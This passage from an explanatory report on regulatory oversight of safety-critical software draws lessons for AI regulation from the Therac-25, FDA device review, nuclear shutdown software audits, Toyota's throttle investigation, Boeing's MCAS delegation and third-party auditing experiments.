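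One programmer had written the Therac-25's software over several years and left very little documentation. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without explaining the figure. When the FDA asked for a documented test plan after the Tyler accidents, AECL replied that no single plan existed because it had tested the hardware and software "separately and together over many years". AECL later sent test results for its repair, and an FDA reviewer noticed that the figures indicated the repair had failed. A technician had filled in the form incorrectly, and nobody at AECL had caught the error.

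The FDA had not examined the Therac-25's software before the machine went on sale. AECL only had to show that the machine was "substantially equivalent" in safety and effectiveness to a product already on the market. Leveson and Turner report that, even after months of study, an FDA director wrote in an internal memo that it was "impossible" for the agency to find every way the software could fail. The FDA therefore insisted on hardware that would stop the beam whatever the software did. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent would be a limit outside the model, such as cutting off its network access, because a filter that is itself a model may fail in similar ways.

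Leveson and Turner thought the agency's response was impressive given its inexperience. They saw good software engineering as a minimum that would not prevent every error, and warned that some companies do less for safety once they have met a standard.

### Reviewing the file before sale

The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) describes the software records that companies should now send with an application. A company should send "enhanced" documentation if, without any safeguards, a software fault would probably put someone at risk of death or serious injury. Otherwise "basic" documentation is enough. In a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2023), FDA staff gave the examples of a forehead thermometer, which needs only basic documentation, and a hospital ventilator, which needs enhanced documentation.

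| Part of the file | Basic | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Plan, assessment and report | Same |
| Software requirements and architecture | Full description | Same |
| Detailed design | Company keeps it; the FDA may ask for it | Company submits it |
| Development and maintenance practices | Summary, or a declaration that the company follows IEC 62304 | Complete plans for maintenance and version control as well, or a fuller declaration |
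| Testing | Summary of all tests, with full results for the whole system | Full results for individual units and their combinations as well |
| Version history | Date and changes for each tested version | Same |
| Known faults | List, with the effect of each on safety | Same |

Companies should number each hazard, make it traceable through the file, and decide what level of risk they will accept before they evaluate any. The likelihood of a software failure is often hard to estimate, so the FDA suggests that companies sometimes assume the failure will happen and concentrate on its consequences. If AECL had done this, it would have had to plan for a computer that selected the wrong mode.

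Reviewers also look for signs that a company wrote its file just for the review. The FDA warns that design records created long after the work can raise doubts about whether the company controlled its design process. If a company's final version differs from the documented one, the company should explain the differences. The hypothetical AI developer that tested checkpoint 41 and released checkpoint 43 would have had to disclose the change or make a false statement. If a device uses machine learning, the FDA asks what data the company used to train the model, when and where it collected them, and what it did about possible bias.

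These are recommendations, and a company may use another method that satisfies the law. The FDA does not tell companies how to develop software, and its reviewers normally see only the records that the company sends. A company's declaration that it follows IEC 62304 is little more than a signed promise, much like the federal attestation form for software suppliers, but the FDA can send someone to check it.

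### Agreeing on changes in advance

A company that retrains a model every few months could not easily apply for permission each time. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The company can make changes without a new application if they follow the plan. The FDA can set performance requirements for the changes and require the company to notify the agency if the device stops working as intended.

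In guidance for AI-enabled devices, the FDA divides a plan into a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its plan might allow it to retrain the model on images from new brands of scanner. Before each release, the company would test the new version on 2,000 images never used for training. It would release that version only if the software found at least 92% of the collapsed lungs and raised no more false alarms than the old version. The company would have to apply again if it wanted the software to look for pneumonia as well.

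A plan like this could prevent the dispute in the invented examination, where the developer argued that three days of extra training was not a "material" change. The developer and the regulator would already have agreed which changes required a new hacking test. A plan covering everything a general-purpose model can do would be harder to write, because training the model to be friendlier, for example, may alter abilities that nobody thought to list. The simplest solution is probably to repeat a fixed set of safety tests after any further training, even though some of the tests will be unnecessary.

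### Inspecting the firm

FDA investigators can enter a device factory at reasonable times and copy the records that the device rules require. Those rules changed on 2 February 2026, when the Quality Management System Regulation took effect. It incorporates ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management at device companies. The FDA considers the standard's requirements substantially similar to its old ones, so most companies probably did not have to change how they design products.

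The inspections changed more. On the same day, the agency dropped its old inspection technique and adopted a manual it had published only three days earlier, according to Ropes & Gray's *A QMSR State of Mind* (2026). AABB's *FDA Implements Quality Management System Regulation for Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency also withdrew its 1997 guidance on design controls. The new method covers routine visits, inspections before approval and investigations of suspected problems, according to Mullen and Baumhardt's *Understanding FDA's Risk-Based Inspection Model Under QMSR* (2026).

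Investigators now begin with the ways a product could hurt someone. *FDA's Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, a presentation by an FDA adviser (Masley-Joseph, 2026), explains that they study the company's risk documents and then check selected parts of its quality system in six areas: management, design, changes, production, suppliers, and the handling of complaints and other data. At a company with an acceptable inspection history, they check at least one item in each area. At a company with no such history, or one seeking approval for a device in the highest risk class, they work through a longer fixed list that includes seven items on design, one of which is software validation.

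For the infusion pump described earlier, which must sound an alarm when air enters the line, an investigator could trace the alarm through the design file and then read complaints from hospitals. If nurses have reported that the alarm did not sound and the company never reconsidered the risk, the FDA may act. Masley-Joseph lists failure to use such feedback in risk management among the more serious findings. Checking complaints as well as the design file is better than reading the file alone, because the complaints come from people who use the product.

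A routine inspection can still miss software problems, because an investigator who has to check only one design item may choose the design review and never look at software validation. Investigators can add items if they find problems, but they may see no reason to if a company has one bad software test and tidy records elsewhere.

FDA inspectors can now see records of management reviews, internal audits and supplier audits, which companies could previously withhold in routine inspections, as PQE Group's *From QSIT to CP 7382.850* explains. These records could show that managers knew about a fault and didn't fix it. The FDA had avoided looking at internal audits because it wanted companies to be frank in them. Some companies may now write less frank ones, much as AI engineers might stop recording their objections if regulators could read them.

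### The Purolea letter

In October 2025 FDA investigators spent three days at Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The case came from the agency's drug centre and fell under drug rules rather than device rules, but it concerned who checks the documents that AI writes, a problem that AI developers also face.

According to the FDA's warning letter of 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the firm told investigators that it had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and production records to comply with FDA rules. The investigators found that the firm had never validated its manufacturing process, which the law requires before drugs go out to customers. The firm replied that it had not known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

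The FDA cited the firm for failing to review what the AI had written, not for using AI as such. It told the firm that an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any AI output used to comply with manufacturing rules. A lawyer quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) also thought the letter did not mean that the agency opposed AI. The letter was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (NutraIngredients, 2026).

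Besides the problems with AI, the investigators saw insects and filth in the building, and the firm had released products without testing them for harmful microbes. It had stopped making drugs by the time the FDA sent the letter. Someone who only read the firm's procedures might have noticed that validation was missing, but would not have known about the insects. The case is too extreme to show how often AI-written documents mislead inspectors at competent companies.

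### The precertification pilot

The FDA launched the Software Precertification pilot in July 2017 because software companies update their products much faster than makers of pacemakers or scanners do. The agency planned to appraise a company's general practice and then decide whether each of its products still needed a review. Any review would be shorter than usual, and the company would monitor all its products in use. FDA official O'Leary told RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, that the agency wanted to replace "episodic" oversight with something more continuous.

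More than 100 companies applied, according to Applied Clinical Trials, and the FDA chose nine: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. It stopped at nine because a federal agency needs White House approval before it asks ten or more people or companies the same questions.

The FDA judged the companies against five "excellence principles": product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity responsibility and a proactive culture. According to its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), FDA staff met the companies in person or online and spoke to software engineers, security specialists, clinicians, and people from customer service and human resources. They asked how each company managed risks, controlled changes, tested its products and dealt with suppliers.

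They also collected data on how well these procedures worked. One measure was the share of repaired defects that stayed repaired. If a company fixed 200 defects and had to reopen 30, its score would be 85%. Other measures included complaints per unit sold and the time needed to restore service after a failed update. The FDA found that such data, tracked over time, were more informative than written procedures alone. But the companies used different definitions, and the agency ended up with more than 250 overlapping measures. Companies could also manipulate some of them. For example, staff could raise the repair score by logging a returning defect as a new one.

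The appraisers noticed that companies differed in maturity. Some could show that staff followed the written procedures. Others could also show that they used their data to monitor safety, and the most mature could point to a specific case where the data led them to improve a product. An examiner could ask an AI developer for similar evidence, such as an example of a release that it delayed or changed because of a test result.

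The results disappointed the FDA. It had deliberately avoided fixed criteria in the early appraisals, and their conclusions were too vague to support decisions about products. In one trial, FDA reviewers reconsidered old applications using information from an appraisal instead of some of the usual software documents. They could work with a detailed report or a plain statement that the company was certified, but short summaries raised more questions than they answered.

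The FDA concluded that appraising a company could not replace checks of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk products. It was also not ready to say which low-risk products could go on sale after an appraisal alone. It thought appraisals could still shorten reviews, leaving reviewers to concentrate on what they could learn only from the product.

The pilot also had legal problems. The FDA could not make companies supply information beyond what existing law required, and it found the material they volunteered hard to compare. It could apply the new approach only to products on the "De Novo" route, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and few products qualified. Any conditions the FDA set for a product in the pilot would also have applied to similar products from companies outside it. The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022, calling the approach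 impractical under current law and saying that a new system would require legislation.

Critics had raised the legal question years earlier. While the pilot was under way, Citeline's *US FDA's Software Pre-Cert Program* reported that at least one industry group argued the FDA needed approval from Congress. In October 2018 the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith also asked the agency what authority it had and how the programme would protect patients. The final report largely bears out the doubts about authority. Silverman, a former head of device compliance at the FDA, still argues in *Digital Health Precertification* that the idea deserves another try with more help from Congress.

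The pilot is weaker evidence on whether good practice makes products safer. The FDA assumed that rigorous development processes result in safe and effective software, and it could hardly have tested that assumption with so few products. The nine companies had also volunteered and knew that the FDA was considering them for lighter regulation. A more reluctant company might have shown the appraisers much less.

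### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

*An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), by the lawyer Andrew Tutt, proposed a federal agency to approve certain algorithms before sale. It compared complex algorithms with drugs, which can be useful even when scientists do not fully understand how they work. *Safe before Sale* (2023), a report by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew on the FDA's oversight of high-risk devices. It recommended requiring developers of large AI models to prove their products safe, with approval at set points and monitoring afterwards.

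The Therac-25 case supports their view that a regulator needs the power to keep a product off the market. A company has a much stronger reason to produce its records when it needs permission to sell. AECL sent the FDA a software test plan only in November 1986, six months after the agency had declared the machine defective and demanded a corrective plan for its approval.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell doubt that the approach would transfer easily to AI. They point out that the product is hard to define, that nobody knows the full range of possible harms, and that several companies may share responsibility for one AI system. The FDA's documentation levels illustrate the first problem because, like the safety levels for aircraft and cars, they depend on knowing how a product will be used. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out requiring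 approval, but think regulators should first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests.

Other critics, such as Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, object that approval before sale would delay useful products and favour large companies that can afford the paperwork. The FDA reduces the delay by clearing many devices that resemble older ones, but the Therac-25 reached the market that way. An AI regulator under pressure to act quickly might be tempted to treat each new model as equivalent to the last, even if its abilities had changed a lot.

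Some proposals would license the developer, either instead of approving the product or in addition to it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency could license work on the most capable models and withdraw the licence if a company broke safety standards. The precertification pilot offers some support for examining the company, since the FDA learned things from the appraisals that it did not see in product files. But a licence that let a developer release new models without further review would go beyond what the FDA would accept for moderate-risk medical software.

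## When the regulator lacks the engineers: borrowed experts and company delegates

A licence for an AI developer would mean little if nobody at the regulator could tell whether the developer deserved it. Regulators of nuclear plants, cars and aircraft have had to judge software that their staff did not fully understand. Canada's nuclear regulator hired a professor, the American road-safety agency borrowed engineers from NASA, and the FAA relied on employees of the aircraft manufacturer.

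### Darlington: hiring a professor

The Darlington nuclear station, east of Toronto, has four reactors, each with two independent systems that can shut it down in an emergency. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. Ontario Hydro, the utility, implemented the logic that triggers them entirely in software, which no Canadian nuclear plant had done before. Its contractor was AECL, which made the Therac-25.

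Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston interviewed people on all sides of the resulting dispute for *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (1993). The regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, told Ontario Hydro in 1982 that it had no objection in principle. In 1985 its auditors found that the programmers were not always following their own development plan, and the board complained that coding had begun before the specification was ready. By the end of 1986 the board was convinced that the software had a serious problem but did not know exactly what.

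The process audits had given a useful warning, but the board could not tell how dangerous the software was. Richard Taylor, a consultant who reviewed the companies' material for the board, said the board had far fewer staff than the companies and routinely audited only their processes. Kurt Asmis, a former director at the regulator, describes the difficulty in *Inspection of Safety Critical Software*. If a reactor's containment building survives a test at 1.15 times its design pressure, engineers can expect it to hold at any lower pressure, but a program that handles two almost identical inputs correctly may still fail on one between them. Asmis writes that the board did not know how software would fail, how likely it was to fail, or whether the usual defences, such as duplicate equipment and design reviews, would help.

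In mid-1987 the board hired David Parnas, a computer scientist then at Queen's University in Ontario. He concluded that the software was not good enough for its purpose and that its documentation made a proper review impossible. He recommended a redesign, but Ontario Hydro and AECL refused, arguing that the code had a good history and that rewriting it could introduce new errors.

The board also relied on other software experts. Harlan Mills confirmed Parnas's findings, and nuclear software specialists in four other countries advised that there might be a serious problem. In November 1988 Ontario Hydro's internal review found that the software did not meet its original design standards. By then, major changes to the code would have delayed the station considerably, so in January 1989 Parnas proposed letting the companies keep the code if they checked all of it against a mathematical specification.

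### How the inspection worked

Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum explain the method in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (2011). Engineers from the two companies wrote a precise specification of what each shutdown system should do, mostly in tables. Separate analysts read the code and made a table for each subprogram, showing how its outputs depended on its inputs. People who had not worked on the code tables then compared them with the specification and investigated every mathematical difference. Finally, the companies presented the results to the board at meetings led by an independent consultant.

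Wassyng and Lawford's *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods* reproduces a table that illustrates the idea, taken from the later version of the software. Operators have one button to request a particular safety setting and another to cancel it.

| "On" button | "Off" button | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not pressed | Not pressed | No change |
| Not pressed | Pressed | Setting cancelled |
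| Pressed | Not pressed | Setting requested |
| Pressed | Pressed | Setting requested |

Every possible situation must match exactly one row. An author writing prose could easily forget to say what happens if someone presses both buttons. If the code cancelled the setting in that case, the last row of its table would differ from the specification, and the inspectors would notice even if no tester had pressed both.

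The software was small, with about 20,000 lines of FORTRAN and Pascal, according to Craigen and colleagues, plus 6,000 of assembler, a language close to the machine's own instructions. Reported sizes differ because much of the text was comments. A later count of the system that drops the rods found only 2,547 executable lines. Even so, the specifications, code and proofs filled 25 three-inch binders for each of the two systems. The inspectors did almost everything by hand, using spreadsheets for the tables. The work took about 35 person-years, with 25 to 30 people involved at one point. Ontario Hydro hired Wassyng for six weeks but kept him for nearly ten months.

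The board allowed the station to run at low power in November 1989, after the inspection of the first system, and at full power in February 1990. Craigen and colleagues estimate that the software problems delayed the licence by at least two or three months, and perhaps by a year. Each month of delay cost Ontario Hydro C$20 million in interest, so even a two-month delay cost about C$40 million. The utility had expected to save C$1 million by using computers. Parnas points out that mechanical problems also delayed the station.

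### Was it worth it?

People who took part still disagree about what the inspection achieved. Parnas says that it found a major error that earlier tests and reviews had missed. Ontario Hydro and AECL maintained that nobody had found a safety-related problem. Craigen and colleagues conclude that the developers made a few code changes for safety reasons. Bill Kelly, a utility engineer who worked on the inspection, says in his talk *Parnas Tables* that the work cost more than $30 million "with no increase in safety", and that it neglected important matters such as timing and the compiler, which translates the code for the machine. Craigen and colleagues put the cost of verification much lower, at a quarter of the C$16 million spent on the shutdown computers.

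The inspection gave the board grounds for a decision, which it had lacked for three years. But the licence letter called the software "acceptable for the present" and "unsuitable in the longer term", and the board ordered a redesign. It also allowed no changes to the existing software, because it would have struggled to judge a change without repeating the whole inspection.

The redesign went better because the companies and the regulator agreed on a standard and detailed procedures before the work began. Engineers wrote mathematical requirements first, then checked the design against the requirements and the code against the design. Lawford and Wassyng describe tools that turned the tables into theorems for a computer program to prove. Because the regulator trusted the staff and their methods, it examined only a "slice" of the finished software. The developers could not predict which slice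 it would choose, so they had to prepare all of the software properly.

An AI regulator could copy the unpredictable slice more easily than the tables. The tables would probably suit only the ordinary code around a model, such as the rules for when an agent must ask a person for permission. Wassyng and colleagues add that the agreement was possible partly because the regulator had few licensees and could spend time with each. Frontier AI also has few developers, at least for now.

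Hiring one eminent expert had a drawback. Ontario Hydro and AECL decided not to investigate other mathematical methods because they saw that the board was listening carefully to Parnas. They also complained that the board had changed its demands during the project and had too much influence over the design, which Parnas denies. The board got second opinions, which reduced the risk that one person's preferences would become the rule, but only after the dispute had started.

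### Sizewell B: making the operator pay for the check

British regulators learned from the Canadian dispute. They published their requirements for the Sizewell B reactor's protection software while the reactor was still under construction. In 1991 a minister told Parliament that the regulators would not let the software operate until Nuclear Electric, the operator, had made an acceptable safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system was safe (UK Parliament, *Sizewell B*). Nuclear Electric set up its own team to assess the supplier's work. Welbourne's *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power* puts the total effort at 250 person-years for about 100,000 lines of code. The software was allowed to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, with a hard-wired system as a backup, according to an official British study, *The use of computers in safety-critical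 applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998). Showing this with 99% confidence takes about 4,600 consecutive successful tests, or 16 days at five minutes each. The weakness was that the assessors answered to Nuclear Electric and had no legal duty to report to the regulator, although the regulator's inspectors could read the company's documents.

Britain still combines outside checks with inspection by the regulator. The engineering firm Atkins won the job of assessing the protection software for the new Hinkley Point C reactors (*Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software*, Nuclear Engineering International, 2020). The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also inspected the use of a tool called Funbase in writing that software. Its inspectors examined "people, process and product" to judge whether the tool would give enough confidence in the final design (ONR,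 2022).

### Toyota: borrowing engineers from NASA

US carmakers certify their own vehicles without approval from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates defects after sale. When drivers complained that their Toyotas had accelerated by themselves, NHTSA found two mechanical causes: accelerator pedals that stuck, and floor mats that trapped the pedals. Some owners blamed the electronics. In these cars a computer opens the throttle in response to signals from the pedal, with no cable between them. NHTSA had few specialists in electronics or software, so in March 2010 it asked NASA for help.

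NASA's engineers concentrated on the 2005 Camry. They used automated tools to search more than 280,000 lines of code for errors, modeled the program's logic and calculated whether the program could run out of time. Vehicles were also tested with electromagnetic radiation. With these methods, NASA found no software defect that could by itself open the throttle wide. It did find "tin whiskers", tiny metal growths that can cause short circuits, in a pedal sensor from a car whose owner had complained. In theory, two electrical faults in a very particular combination could make the sensor mimic a genuine pedal signal, but NASA saw no sign of this in the complaints and warranty records.

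NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) explains that the electronic throttle system was too complex for anyone to prove that it could not cause unintended acceleration. The US Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent department, quoted NASA's lead engineer as saying that the team had found "no evidence" that an electronic malfunction caused large accelerations. But Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, went much further than NASA. "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas. Period," he said, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*.

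### A second look at the same code

Michael Barr, a specialist in software built into devices, later examined the code on behalf of people suing Toyota. He and his colleagues had access to it in a guarded room for roughly a year and a half, compared with about ten months for NASA's whole study. In October 2013 Barr testified in Oklahoma for Jean Bookout, whose 2005 Camry had crashed in 2007, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz.

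Barr said that a fault in the computer's memory could stop the task that controlled the throttle while the engine kept running. The throttle could then stay open, and several safety checks would stop too, because the same task ran them. He also criticised the engineering practice. The code contained thousands of variables that many parts of the program could change, and it violated a widely used coding guide for cars tens of thousands of times.

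Some of Barr's testimony concerned the information NASA had received. NASA believed that the main processor's memory could detect and correct certain errors, but Barr found that it could not. Toyota had calculated that the program would use at most 41% of a memory area called the stack. Barr calculated 94%, before counting some functions that could use more. A stack overflow could corrupt the data that kept the throttle task running. Barr also read a program that NASA had not reviewed, which ran on a second chip that monitored the main processor.

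The jury held Toyota liable and awarded $3 million. Toyota settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages. The verdict does not prove that the software caused the crash, because a fault of this kind would leave no trace, and Barr was working for one side. Crash recorders that NHTSA examined in other cases mostly pointed to drivers pressing the wrong pedal. The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because NASA was looking for a defect that would explain the complaints, whereas Barr was examining whether the software could fail dangerously and whether Toyota had built it well. Someone at NHTSA needed to understand this difference before commissioning NASA's study.

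The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed NHTSA's work in *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* (2012), before Barr testified. They considered the decision to close the investigation justified, but were troubled that NHTSA could not answer the public's questions about electronics convincingly without NASA's help. They advised the agency to learn more about how manufacturers make electronics safe, set up a standing panel of outside experts, and review whether its defect investigators had the right skills and tools. They did not recommend that NHTSA approve designs in advance, as the FAA does, because this would take far more staff and a different kind of regulation.

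Before an accident happens, a standing panel can advise the regulator on what to look for. The EU's scientific panel on general-purpose AI has a similar role, but the AI Office's staff still have to decide what to ask it and what to do with its reply.

### Boeing: employees who make findings for the regulator

American law lets the FAA authorise people outside the agency to make findings on its behalf. Littlewood and colleagues visited Boeing and the FAA in the 1990s to see how this worked for the flight-control computers of the Boeing 777. The delegates, called Designated Engineering Representatives, were Boeing employees, but the FAA appointed each one and reviewed the appointments every year. Delegates needed eight years of relevant experience, and a university degree could count for four of those years. The four delegates who worked on the flight-control software ran random tests and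 followed random paths through the documents, but sent the FAA very little formal paperwork.

Littlewood and colleagues were impressed by the delegates, who were usually present from the start of a project and knew more about it than an outsider could. Unlike the assessors at Sizewell B, the delegates reported directly to the regulator. The researchers thought that open pressure from the company was unlikely, but they warned of divided loyalties and of people too close to a project to see it afresh. Delegates also had no authority to interpret policy for new technology, so when Boeing proposed a design for the 777 that existing policy did not cover, the decision went to the FAA.

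The FAA later shifted delegation from individuals to organisations. Under rules adopted in 2005, a company could run a unit that made findings for the agency, and Boeing's began work in 2009. Boeing now chose most of the unit's members, who reported to managers inside the company. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw the unit's roughly 1,500 members.

### How the FAA lost sight of MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS read the aircraft's angle from only one of two sensors at a time. Faulty readings triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft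 crashed, killing 346 people.

MCAS, as Boeing first described it to the FAA, worked only at high speed and in unusual manoeuvres, and could move the stabiliser by at most about 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing this change. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not. Boeing had also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

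MCAS did what its requirements specified. The crashes happened because those requirements were dangerous, not because of a coding error of the kind that inspectors looked for at Darlington. Boeing's safety analysis rated an unwanted activation as "major" in normal flight and "hazardous" in more extreme manoeuvres, because it assumed that pilots would react within a few seconds. A "catastrophic" rating would have prevented MCAS from depending on one sensor, because under FAA rules no single failure may have a catastrophic effect. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and had judged the result catastrophic.

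In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. It found that nobody had presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function. Information about MCAS was spread across many documents and went to groups that had little contact with each other, so the FAA could not assess the system independently. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegates, but said that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the FAA is sufficiently involved.

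In a harsher report in September 2020, the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, concealment by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It found that delegates had known of problems and not told the agency. In 2013, for instance, Boeing staff discussed describing MCAS as part of an older system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training, and a delegate agreed. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the delegates who replied said they had perceived possible undue pressure.

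In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight of the 737 MAX 8* (2021), the inspector general concluded that FAA engineers had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments. The agency's guidance was also poorly suited to new functions added to old designs. The FAA had delegated about a third of the certification plans to Boeing at the start of the project and nearly nine in ten by late 2016. Delegating more work as a project proceeds is normal, but here it made the FAA less likely to notice that MCAS had become more powerful.

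In January 2020, however, a committee appointed by the transportation secretary supported the delegation system and doubted that treating the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would have made it safer. The FAA could not realistically check every finding itself. Boeing's engineers often knew the aircraft better, but their knowledge helped the FAA only if they passed it on.

### Delegation after the crashes

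Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the individual members of a company's unit and assign advisers to them. The law prohibits companies from interfering with the work of unit members and protects the members' right to speak directly to the FAA. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the flight controls without the pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate findings about critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how people will react.

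These changes have not removed the pressure on delegates. An expert panel set up under the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had made retaliation harder but not impossible. The panel also found that senior managers and other employees had very different views of the company's safety culture.

The system remains in use in 2026. In 2019 the FAA stopped Boeing's delegates from issuing the final certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for 787s. It renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years in May 2025, and that September it let the delegates issue some of these certificates again, alternating weeks with its own inspectors. The FAA may be able to tell from the results if the delegates miss more faults than the inspectors do.

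### What a regulator cannot borrow

Canada's board accepted the idea of software in 1982 but hired Parnas only in 1987. Advice at the start about what evidence it would need might have prevented most of the dispute. Early advice would not have been enough for MCAS, because the dangerous change came halfway through the project. An AI regulator would therefore have to agree with the developer on the evidence before a large training run starts, and require the developer to report later changes that could undermine that evidence.

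Each kind of expert depended on someone with a stake in the findings. NASA had no stake in Toyota's sales but relied on the company for some technical facts. Barr had more time and checked those facts, but one side in a lawsuit was paying him. Boeing's delegates knew the most but also had the most to lose by speaking up. A regulator can partly correct for this by getting a second opinion, as the Canadian board did, and by giving its experts enough access to check the company's answers. Auditors hired by AI developers have a similar conflict of interest.

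AI developers' own staff could probably serve as delegates for routine checks, such as whether the released weights match the tested checkpoint or whether the list of test runs is complete. Under the FAA's limit on the 777 delegates, the regulator would have to make most judgements about severe risks itself, because almost everything important at a frontier developer is new technology.

To make those judgements, the regulator's own staff need to know what to ask. Suppose the regulator in the invented examination had borrowed excellent engineers but asked them only whether the hacking test of 2 April was scored correctly. The engineers could have found the 60 crashes and reported accurately on checkpoint 41, even though customers were using checkpoint 43.

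The Canadian board had a staff member, Jim Kendall, who recognised that the software was a problem beyond the board's expertise and suggested Parnas. Taylor took one or two months to learn the tabular method, then wrote many of the proofs himself. When his results differed from Ontario Hydro's, he asked the company why.

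## Outside auditors and who checks them

A regulator that lacks engineers can also require the developer to hire an outside auditor and publish the result. Listed companies already have their accounts audited this way. Unlike Boeing's delegates, a third-party auditor is not an employee of the company it examines, but it usually depends on that company for its fee and next year's contract.

### The case for private auditors, and the conflict of interest

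Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone will have the expertise, staff and speed to examine frontier developers well. A private firm can match developers' salaries, hire people in weeks, and bring in subcontractors for subjects such as biosecurity. An auditor with several clients also learns what normal practice is, which helps when the standard is the "state of the art".

Cost is a weak objection for companies of this size. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a basic audit of one AI system would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that a broader audit lasting several months might cost $1 million or more. $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

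The conflict of interest is harder to deal with. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed in December 2001. This can happen without a bribe, because an auditor who delivers bad news may lose the client, and other potential clients will notice. An evaluator that refuses payment avoids part of the problem, but it still needs the developer to invite it back.

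### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to reduce this conflict comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required certain polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half kept the usual system, in which each plant chose and paid its auditor. For the others, Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once:

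- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed rate high enough to cover proper measurements.
- They sent other engineers to repeat a random selection of the measurements, a procedure called a back-check.
- In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to their accuracy.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but back-checks showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests auditors were choosing numbers that would pass. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied.

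The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the fall. This is a rare case in which researchers showed, with a randomised experiment, that better auditing changed what the audited companies did. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator required auditors to be assigned at random.

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. It would also be harder to run with AI developers. An engineer can put a second probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, but two competent auditors might disagree about whether a developer's hacking test was adequate. Another difficulty is that the experiment in Gujarat relied on having many auditors who could do the same job.

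Random back-checks are also less likely to catch a dishonest auditor when there are few developers to audit, as in frontier AI. Suppose an overseer repeats one audit in five, chosen at random. If an auditor falsifies ten reports, the overseer has an 89% chance of picking at least one of them. If the auditor has only two clients and falsifies both reports, the chance is 36%. An overseer of frontier AI audits would probably have to repeat most of them, which is feasible because there would be so few.

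### What Illinois will require

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. California and New York require safety frameworks and incident reports but no audit. The Illinois Senate voted 52 to 5 for the law, SB 315, and the House voted 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

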